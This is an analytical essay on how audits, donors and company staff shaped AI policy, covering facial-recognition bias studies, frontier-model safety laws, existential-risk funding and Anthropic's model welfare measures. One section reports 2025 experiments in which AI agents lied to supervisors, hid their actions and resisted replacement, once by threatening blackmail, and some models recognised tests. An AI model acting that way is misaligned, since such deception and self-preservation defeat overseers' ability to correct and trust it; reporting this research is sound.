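
Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden to get a good balance of men and women and a wide range of skin types, which a dermatologist then checked. The error rates were:

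| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The companies could have advertised overall accuracy of 88 to 94%, which would have hidden these differences. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the result. They found much the same pattern in the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included many people of each skin type.

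They sent their findings to the companies before publication, then named the companies publicly. All three released new versions of their systems within seven months. A repeat of the test in August 2018 found that the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's system, which was not in the first test, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

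This is the clearest evidence in the history of algorithmic bias that a measurement changed behaviour. The three companies improved most for the group the study had shown they were failing, and two companies outside the study lagged behind. But the improvement did not spread far beyond the companies under scrutiny. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a later test on photographs of celebrities. The gap between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was at most half a percentage point at Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been publicly audited by then, but 19 points at Clarifai, which had not. *Saving Face* also warns that companies concentrate on the groups and tasks that auditors have already tested.

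### The 2020 pauses in sales to police

Gender Shades had tested whether software could guess people's gender, but police use facial recognition to identify people. Two later tests examined identification. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's software to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mug shots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them (Fortune, 2020). Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a lower confidence setting than Amazon recommended for police. The test nevertheless gave legislators a personal reason to worry, much as election deepfakes did. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on 189 algorithms and found that many produced far more false matches for Asian and black faces than for white ones.

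In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, partly on the ground that it would worsen racial injustice. The large vendors continued to offer it for another year.

Three companies changed their policies on selling facial recognition within a few days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM withdrew its general-purpose products, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police departments until a federal law governed the technology. Microsoft had no existing sales to police departments to end, according to New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020).

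IBM cited bias as its reason, Microsoft cited human rights and Amazon gave no specific reason, according to MeriTalk's *Tech giants back away from facial recognition amid bias concerns*. IBM's chief executive also told Congress that AI needed testing for bias and that the results should be "audited and reported", according to FEDagent's *IBM, Amazon Halt Use of Facial Recognition for Law Enforcement*. Buolamwini and Gebru had called for something similar.

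When the companies acted, Gender Shades had been public for more than two years and the NIST report for six months, so the protests best explain the timing. The audits help explain why the companies gave up this product rather than something else they sold to police. Without the audits, executives looking for a response to a police killing would have had less reason to think of facial recognition.

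### Bias on the federal agenda

If measurements drive policy, officials should cite them when they discuss a problem. The federal documents that Schiff studied can be used to test this, since they cover the years of COMPAS, Gender Shades and the NIST report.

Ethical concerns appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, and fairness and bias in 41. But ethics was the main theme of only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. About 96% of the events officials cited were economic, technical or geopolitical. Officials rarely cited biased facial recognition or wrongful arrests. Only 13 documents contained any statistics about social or ethical harm.

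Federal officials had adopted the concern about algorithmic bias but very rarely used the evidence for it. They often presented fairness as a way to make the public trust AI and buy more of it. Schiff also quotes a 2019 plan in which NIST and the Commerce Department reported broad agreement that ethics belonged in technical standards but doubted whether there was "yet sufficient scientific and technical basis" for including it. The dispute over fairness measures may have contributed to that doubt, though the plan concerned ethics in general.

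Schiff coded the documents alone. Nearly all of them came from the executive branch, so the study cannot show what members of Congress or city councillors were reading. The laws that followed came from cities, states and the European Union.

### How three laws handled the choice of measure

A 2021 New York City law lets employers use hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Few employers have done so. The city's rules require the auditor to compare how often the software selects or favours applicants of each sex and race, including combinations such as black women.

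Comparing selection rates avoids the problem that divided Northpointe and ProPublica. To calculate false alarms, an auditor must know how rejected applicants would have performed, which nobody knows. Selection rates can be calculated without this. Chouldechova notes that comparing them suits employment, where the law may call for it, but is hard to justify for predicting crime. US regulators had also used the method for decades. Sweeney describes their rule of thumb, under which an employer may face a discrimination case if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. New York's audit law does not use even this threshold as a pass mark. It requires an employer to publish a bad result, but not to stop using the tool.

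The research has a more direct link to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. In the 2020 white paper that preceded the act, the European Commission cited Gender Shades and a study of risk scores for young offenders in Catalonia as evidence of bias. Under the act, high-risk systems include hiring software, tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, and many uses of facial recognition. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. The act sets no maximum difference in error rates and does not specify whether systems should meet predictive parity or equal error rates.

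Colorado's AI Act, also passed in 2024 and since repealed, required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It relied on existing law to define discrimination, which left regulators and courts to choose how to measure it.

All three legislatures passed laws without resolving the dispute over fairness. The dispute made it harder to set a numerical limit, but not to impose a duty to test or take care. Legislators accepted that bias existed because it had been measured, and in New York and Brussels measurement also provided a remedy, testing. But measurement could not determine how much bias to allow, which made the laws weaker.

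### Tests of deception and hacking in 2025 and 2026

The bias studies measured products already on sale. Later demonstrations mostly concerned what AI models might do, which makes them a harder test of the explanation.

In 2025, developers and outside testers published experiments in which AI models acted as agents in invented workplaces. Some models lied to the people supervising them, hid what they had done or tried to prevent their own replacement, in the best-known case by threatening blackmail. Tests in 2026 found deceptive behaviour in newer models too. Sceptics objected that the testers had written scenarios in which bad behaviour was the obvious move, and some models appeared to recognise that they were being tested. The experiments showed that models could behave this way, but gave little idea of how often they would in ordinary use.

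California acted on evidence of this kind. In June 2025, an expert report commissioned by its governor discussed signs of strategic deception by models, and the state's law on frontier developers followed that September. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Legislators therefore took the experiments as a reason to watch for deception outside such tests. The close match between the law's wording and the experiments suggests that the experiments influenced the wording. They were probably not the reason for the law, which built on a broader bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

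Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability brought a faster response. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from general release and gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of the model and published the results.

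These officials acted within days, whereas the EU's AI Act came eight years after ProPublica's investigation. But a meeting and a published test bind nobody and are far easier to arrange than a statute. The officials also had less to argue about, because the owner of a piece of software can check whether a flaw lets an intruder in. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve already supervised banks' defences against hackers, so they could treat the model as a new source of a danger they already dealt with. No office had a similar responsibility for models that deceive their developers, so California had to create the reporting duty by law.

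## Money and organisations, and the case of existential risk

For most of its history, existential risk from AI had no victims to testify and almost nothing to measure. A few wealthy donors funded work on it anyway. When officials became interested in 2023, they found researchers with draft rules, non-profits that could test models, and advisers already working in government offices. If money can turn an unpopular idea into policy, this case is the most likely to show it.

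Donors call this kind of spending field-building. In Kingdon's terms, it pays for the policy stream.

### Twenty-five years of institutes and donors

The Singularity Institute started in 2000 with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later donated. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no university post and published mostly online. Many of today's prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

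Universities made the idea more respectable. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* there. (Oxford closed the institute in 2024.) In 2012 Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2014 Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in January 2015, and it spent most of the money on research grants. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre on the subject at Berkeley.

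Much larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good for a given amount of money. In October 2023 Politico traced the organisation's spending on AI policy in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The grants it identified included:

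| Recipient | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | 2017 | $30 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellowships in government | 2022 | about $3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | $5.2 million |
| RAND Corporation, a think tank, for AI risk | 2023 | $5.5 million |
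| RAND Corporation, for biosecurity | 2023 | $10 million |

Between January 2024 and late 2025, when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, a publication that it also funds. Other donors gave less steadily. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth about $665 million. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, which made large grants for less than a year before his exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

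The early money did not persuade the AI profession. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) remarked that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They knew several AI safety agendas, including two from MIRI, so their complaint was that even sympathetic researchers avoided spelling out the danger.

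They suggested four reasons. Existential safety involves so many people's interests that it is a difficult goal for a single researcher. Computer scientists did not customarily write about the harm their inventions might do. Most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, so researchers used those to explain it. And science fiction had popularised the idea before scholars took it up, which put some academics off. Krueger later told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe".

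The number of paid staff has grown quickly since. By one count, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and another 100 on related policy and advocacy. In 2025, about 600 worked on technical safety and 500 on policy and advocacy. The count is probably too low because it covers only organisations its compiler could find, but it suggests that policy and advocacy grew much faster than technical research.

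Publications have grown faster. At three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of that year's conferences still to come. This count uses a broad definition of safety, and many of the papers never mention extinction. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had an identifiable link to a specialist safety organisation or funder, compared with only about 16% in 2026. Even if the count misses some links, most of the recent growth seems to have come from researchers whom the field's donors did not fund.

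Donors can reasonably claim to have kept the subject alive until 2022. After that, it attracted people without them.

### How a small field reproduced itself

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, investigates how the field recruits people and produces knowledge. An abstract of their research from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes an "epistemic community", by which they mean a network of people with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It formed when overlapping groups merged, some interested in effective altruism, some in existential risk, and some in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks.

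The researchers analysed four activities that sustain the community:

- Online community-building: web forums introduce newcomers to the arguments, and career advisers direct them to jobs. A student can meet the idea in a reading group and enter a safety career without ever consulting an academic department.
- Forecasting: members publish estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is. These numbers make a speculative danger easier to discuss and compare with others.
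- Research papers: members turn moral worries into technical problems that a programmer can work on, often releasing the results online before formal review.
- Prize competitions: a funder offers cash for work on a question it has chosen. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an essay that substantially changed its views on AI.

Each activity helps the others. Forecasts persuade students that the problem is urgent, students find prizes and training through forums, and some of the winners later write papers or make their own forecasts. Members then take jobs across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community has people to consult wherever a debate about AI begins.

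The same closeness has drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) mentions, in its summary of the research, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a risk that everyone comes to think alike, and the outsized influence of a fairly small group on policy. Transformer describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and homes. Such a group can agree on a proposal quickly, but its members may also mistake their agreement for evidence that the proposal is right.

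Ahmed and her colleagues explain how the community grew and spread, which is different from measuring its effect on any law. For that, it helps to know when experts tend to influence policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. Experts have more influence if:

1. The issue is uncertain and already has officials' attention.
2. They have access to decision-makers.
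3. The field has respected data and technical questions, and its goals fit with those of existing institutions.
4. They get involved early, or while specialists rather than politicians are handling the matter.
5. They are credible, and more united than their rivals.

Donors can pay for access, research and some of the unity. They have much less control over whether officials are paying attention.

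### Fellows and lobbyists in Washington

Fellowships were the most direct route into government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in Congress or federal agencies. Horizon, which Open Philanthropy helped to create in 2022, used this law to place specialists in offices that had few of their own.

By October 2023, three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other current or former fellows worked in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also found that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and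 Tuna's organisations, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Many fellows got permanent jobs when their terms ended.

Think tanks were a second route. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He testified on existential risk that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his own fear of the technology.

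The field had access, but Congress did not follow its advice. In 2024 the two leaders of the House task force on AI told Politico they remained unconvinced. Ted Lieu, the Democrat, said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

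One reason may be that the largest donors paid for research and fellowships much more readily than for lobbying, which US tax law restricts for charities and foundations. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. In 2025 its director, Green-Lowe, announced that the field's traditional donors had declined to support it and that it might have to close within 30 days.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), took up similar work. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by the group's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports more than 300 meetings with lawmakers in several countries. With roughly one member of staff in Washington, the group briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months. It treats the work like sales, measuring how many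 briefings lead a politician to sign a statement or speak in public. Of the 120 supporters who had signed, about 110 were in Britain.

The group reported that no one had ever explained extinction risk to most of the lawmakers it met. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the donors' network had captured Washington, although the group was raising money and so had a reason to describe lawmakers as uninformed and cheap to reach. It estimates that a $50 million annual budget would have only about a 10% chance of achieving a ban.

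Campaigners also tried to reach the public. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, February 2026) reported an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute for more regulation of AI.

Congress became much more interested that September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents and a widely publicised resignation from Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026), dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals after years of limited action. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra and Geoffrey Hinton as the three experts Sanders had lined up to brief senators. Tegmark was from the Future of Life Institute and Cotra had spent years at Open Philanthropy, but Hinton, a neural network pioneer, owed none of his reputation to the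 field's donors.

The donors had been spending for years before this burst of interest, so their money cannot explain its timing, though it helps explain who was available to brief the senators.

### What governments adopted

The first policies created expertise without binding any company. Britain invested £100 million in a Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, a sum noted in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own inside NIST. Both have since changed their names. Later measures placed duties on developers:

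| Measure | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes, 2023 | Nobody, since developers cooperate voluntarily | Government staff test models for dangerous abilities and develop better tests |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft |
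| California's SB 53, 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
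| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Training operations are the individual calculations a computer performs to build a model. Legislators use the number of these operations as a rough guide to how capable, and so how dangerous, the model may be.

A safety framework is a company's written account of which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results it would consider too risky, and how it will respond to them. California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incidents covered include those in which a model helps with biological weapons, carries out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's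 control.

None of these measures requires a licence to train a model, and no state official has to approve a framework before a company can release the model. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a business with revenue above $500 million. The European Union can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Would ChatGPT have been enough?

A rival explanation is that capable models would have led to similar laws even if donors had not funded any institutes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public saw for itself what AI could do, and governments responded within a year.

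This account explains the timing well. When ChatGPT appeared, the Singularity Institute was 22 years old, Oxford's institute was 17, and Open Philanthropy had been making multimillion-dollar grants for several years. Between them they had not produced any binding law on existential risk. The federal documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff studied were mainly about innovation and competition with other countries. Both safety institutes followed within twelve months of ChatGPT's release.

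The European record complicates the story slightly. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set out no duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to have the act cover them, and the version that national governments agreed in December 2022 did. The governments had drafted those provisions before ChatGPT's release, which came only days before the agreement. But they already knew of earlier large language models, and their text mostly concerned models that other companies might build into high-risk products. The duties on systemic risk came a year later, when ChatGPT was famous.

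Model capability is a weaker explanation of what governments adopted. If capability determined regulation, countries facing the same models should have written similar rules. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, issued months after ChatGPT's release, mainly controlled the content these systems could produce and required security assessments for services offered to the public. China had very few organisations like those Western donors had built. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that censors the press would probably have started with content anyway.

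American documents also differed from one another in what they meant by safety. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* with SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The blueprint treated safety as preventing harm in ordinary use, including discrimination, and recommended independent audits. SB 1047 focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. Wang points out that a model could be safe under one document and unsafe under the other. The blueprint appeared a month before ChatGPT, so new capabilities may account for part of the difference. But the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of Open Philanthropy's grant recipients, co-sponsored SB 1047.

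Safety frameworks are the best case for tracing an idea from the funded field into law. In 2023 a team now called METR, which began as a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposed that developers decide in advance which AI abilities would be too dangerous without stronger protections. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within about eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies made a similar promise at a government summit in Seoul. In 2025 California passed a law requiring developers to publish their frameworks, and New York and Illinois passed comparable requirements.

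The sequence makes it unlikely that legislators invented the idea independently, but it doesn't prove that they needed METR. Nuclear plants and other hazardous industries already had to write safety plans, and a legislative aide could have borrowed from those. But the specific idea of tying precautions to a model's dangerous abilities is harder to find outside the funded field.

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed" a White House executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that California later used. Matheny had reason to exaggerate RAND's importance to his own staff, but his statement is consistent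 with the order's contents.

Funding helped the field put several proposals in front of officials. Besides published frameworks, its members proposed licences, a pause in training and an outright ban, and some lobbied much harder for these than for the frameworks. Legislators chose the frameworks, the mildest option, which companies already practised and which cost them least. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the safety community's success partly to tests that yield numbers and proposals that officials can add to existing rules. This matches Kingdon's account of which solutions survive.

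The most defensible reading is that governments acted when they did largely because AI was becoming more capable, and that much of what they adopted came from the funded field. Drafting records could overturn this reading if they showed that legislative staff took the main provisions from other industries' laws before speaking to anyone in the field. It could also be overturned if a country with capable AI companies and no funded safety groups passed the same kind of law without copying California or the European Union.

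The two causes also overlap more than this reading implies, because the field helped to create the companies. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, one of their first investors, through a Singularity Institute conference. OpenAI's founders cited the dangers of advanced AI when they started it in 2015, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. People who worried about powerful AI therefore funded some of the work that advanced it, and ChatGPT was partly a product of the same network.

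### The charge that donors bought influence

Critics have made three separate accusations, and the evidence for them differs.

One criticism is about process. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for *Fortune*, called the influence covert.

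Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not screen applicants for their views on AI risk and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Older bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows, and some Horizon fellows have publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though candidates need not hold any particular worldview. A funder can shape a programme without giving anyone instructions, by influencing who hears of it and applies, so the demand for disclosure is reasonable whether or not any fellow changed a bill.

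Critics also say that concern about existential risk serves AI companies. Some of the people involved had close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, Matheny had just joined a trust that oversees it, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to its president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licences would entrench the few companies able to obtain them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the largest models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to philanthropy.

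The laws that passed support Levine on this point, since they contain no licences and the American ones put most of their duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. The companies have also disagreed with each other. OpenAI's chief executive called for licences in 2023 while an Anthropic co-founder opposed them, and parts of the industry later spent heavily against state AI laws. The companies may still have gained from the laws that passed, because they write their own frameworks and a mild law can make a stricter one seem unnecessary.

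This accusation returned in the autumn of 2026, from both right and left. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence of groups that warn about AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason for a slowdown. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry imposed the extinction story. That is historically wrong. The Singularity Institute predates OpenAI by 15 years and Anthropic by 21, though companies may well have used the story since.

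The remaining accusation is that existential risk distracts from present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the 2022 blueprint, argued that Congress pays attention to technology only briefly and might get just one chance to act. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a similar complaint about data centres and military AI. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time.

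Legislatures, at least, addressed both current harms and longer-term risks. The European Union put its rules on biased hiring software and its duties for the largest models in the same act. American states passed most of their deepfake laws after 2023, when existential risk also reached their agendas, and the one federal law on AI harms from that period was the Take It Down Act. Distraction from current harms is more plausible inside companies and research budgets. According to the 2023 article in *Science*, large AI companies were reportedly investing in long-term safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products.

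## Staff inside AI companies, and the case of model welfare

A company can start or stop work on a concern without asking a legislature, and a few executives usually make the decision. Employees who can reach those executives therefore have an advantage over outside campaigners, who might spend years trying to get the same proposal heard. The employees don't need a sympathetic victim or a majority vote. They also know what the company is building, can test it before release, and can draft a rule that its engineers can carry out.

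Model welfare is the best case for this explanation because the other routes were largely closed. Officials would not accept a chatbot's testimony that it was suffering, and no test could show whether it was. The concern should not have got far by Perry and Uuk's requirements, since few people found the situation intolerable or thought it a matter for government. Yet Anthropic adopted its first measure less than a year after hiring someone to work on the subject.

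### From philosophy to a job at Anthropic

For half a century after Putnam's 1964 paper, the moral status of machines was mainly a subject for philosophers and novelists. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aimed to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risked doing so. No government took up the idea. Two years later David Chalmers, a prominent philosopher of mind, put the chance that existing language models were conscious below one in ten, but thought their successors would be much stronger candidates for consciousness.

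Chalmers also co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024), a ten-author report that turned the philosophy into requests to companies. It argued that by about 2035 some AI systems might matter morally for their own sake, and described two ways this could happen. In the first, consciousness is enough to make a being matter, and some AI systems have computational features that are enough for consciousness. One possible feature is a "global workspace", through which specialised parts of a system make information available to all the others. The second replaces consciousness with "robust agency", meaning certain abilities to plan, reason and choose actions.

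Long and colleagues claimed only that each step of their argument had a realistic chance of being true. To reject their conclusion, a sceptic must be nearly certain that one of the steps is false, or hold that a small chance of harming AI systems does not justify even modest preparation. They warned that treating a mere object as a being with interests could also do serious harm, so they did not advise companies simply to err on the side of caution. But they feared that an industry that depended on AI systems would be slow to accept evidence that those systems suffer, as they believe farming has been with animals.

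They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. One of the main authors, Kyle Fish, wrote his part while at Eleos AI Research and joined Anthropic in autumn 2024 as its first dedicated welfare researcher. Anthropic has since taken all three steps:

| Date | What Anthropic did | Closest recommendation |
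|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end persistently abusive conversations | Prepare |
| November 2025 | Promised to keep retired models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them | Prepare |
| January 2026 | Published a "constitution" for Claude that calls its moral status "deeply uncertain" | Acknowledge |
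| February 2026 | Reported how likely Claude Opus 4.6 considered itself to be conscious | Assess |
| October 2026 | Announced a ban on needless cruelty to its models | Prepare |

The company's programme closely matches the proposals, and Fish worked on both. But he had already joined Anthropic when the report came out, so its publication cannot have persuaded the company to hire him. Sam Bowman, who led safety research there, had also argued in a personal capacity that Anthropic should "lay the groundwork for AI welfare commitments", starting with easy measures that seemed clearly beneficial. Fish joined a company where a senior colleague agreed with him and executives were willing to pay for the work. He probably had more influence on what Anthropic did about model welfare than on whether it acted at all.

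### The ban on cruelty

On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude models. The ban took effect on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes the company's explanation that the ban covers only extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing.

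The main means of enforcement is the tool from August 2025 that lets Claude end a conversation. Claude first refuses and tries to redirect the user, and ends the conversation only if the abuse continues. It does not end the conversation if the user seems likely to harm themselves or someone else. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the policy does not explicitly threaten cruel users with a ban. Cruelty could still lead to a ban, since Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, restrict, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking its rules.

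Anthropic can enforce rules on a large scale. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, before the cruelty rule existed, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But Goa points out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) that the company has never published how often Claude ends a conversation.

Anthropic bases the measures on Claude's behaviour and does not claim that it has feelings. In tests before August 2025, Claude Opus 4 consistently avoided harmful tasks, showed apparent distress when users pushed it towards abusive material, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Nobody knows whether any experience lies behind this behaviour. People at Anthropic estimated the chance that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was conscious at between 0.15% and 15%. In April 2025 Fish told the *New York Times* that he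 thought the chance for current models was about 15%.

According to Goa, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently gave itself a 15 to 20% chance of being conscious. This is weak evidence of consciousness, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes the question as open. The model may also have learned from published estimates such as Fish's.

All these measures cost Anthropic little. Most users will never have Claude end a conversation, and storing old weights is inexpensive compared with training new models. The exemption for testing matters more. Safety researchers deliberately put models under pressure, for instance by telling them they are about to be replaced, and a rule against distressing a model without its consent could stop much of that work. Anthropic wrote its ban to avoid this conflict. The ban also applies only to users, so it does not restrict how Anthropic trains, copies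 or sells Claude.

### A few dozen people and one committed company

The field remains tiny. In 2024 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people working on the most important questions about the moral status of digital minds, a small fraction of the number in AI safety. No total for the field's funding seems to have been published. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has begun to make grants. guneyulasturker, an Effective Altruism Forum user who planned to found an organisation in the field, wrote that these grants had started to increase the number of people working on digital sentience. Donors may eventually build up this field as they built up AI safety, but Anthropic took its first measures before they had done so.

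Other companies have done less. Google advertised in 2024 for a scientist to study "machine cognition, consciousness and multi-agent systems", among other subjects. In guidelines published in 2025, OpenAI told its models to treat their own consciousness as an unresolved question, but the guidelines did not protect the models from users. No large developer other than Anthropic appears to have a rule against mistreating its models, and no government requires one.

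### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws in the opposite direction. In 2022 Idaho barred AI from legal personhood, the status that lets a corporation own property, make contracts and sue. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade any government body in the state to recognise AI as a legal person.

All three laws passed before Fish joined Anthropic, so legislators were not reacting to its welfare programme. The laws also targeted more than AI. Idaho's covers animals and "environmental elements", and Utah's lists bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects. Campaigners elsewhere had won legal rights for rivers, and AI was easy to add to a list meant to prevent similar outcomes. Hardly anyone lobbied against the laws.

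A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, which deals only with AI, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. It would also make the people who develop or use a system responsible for any harm it causes.

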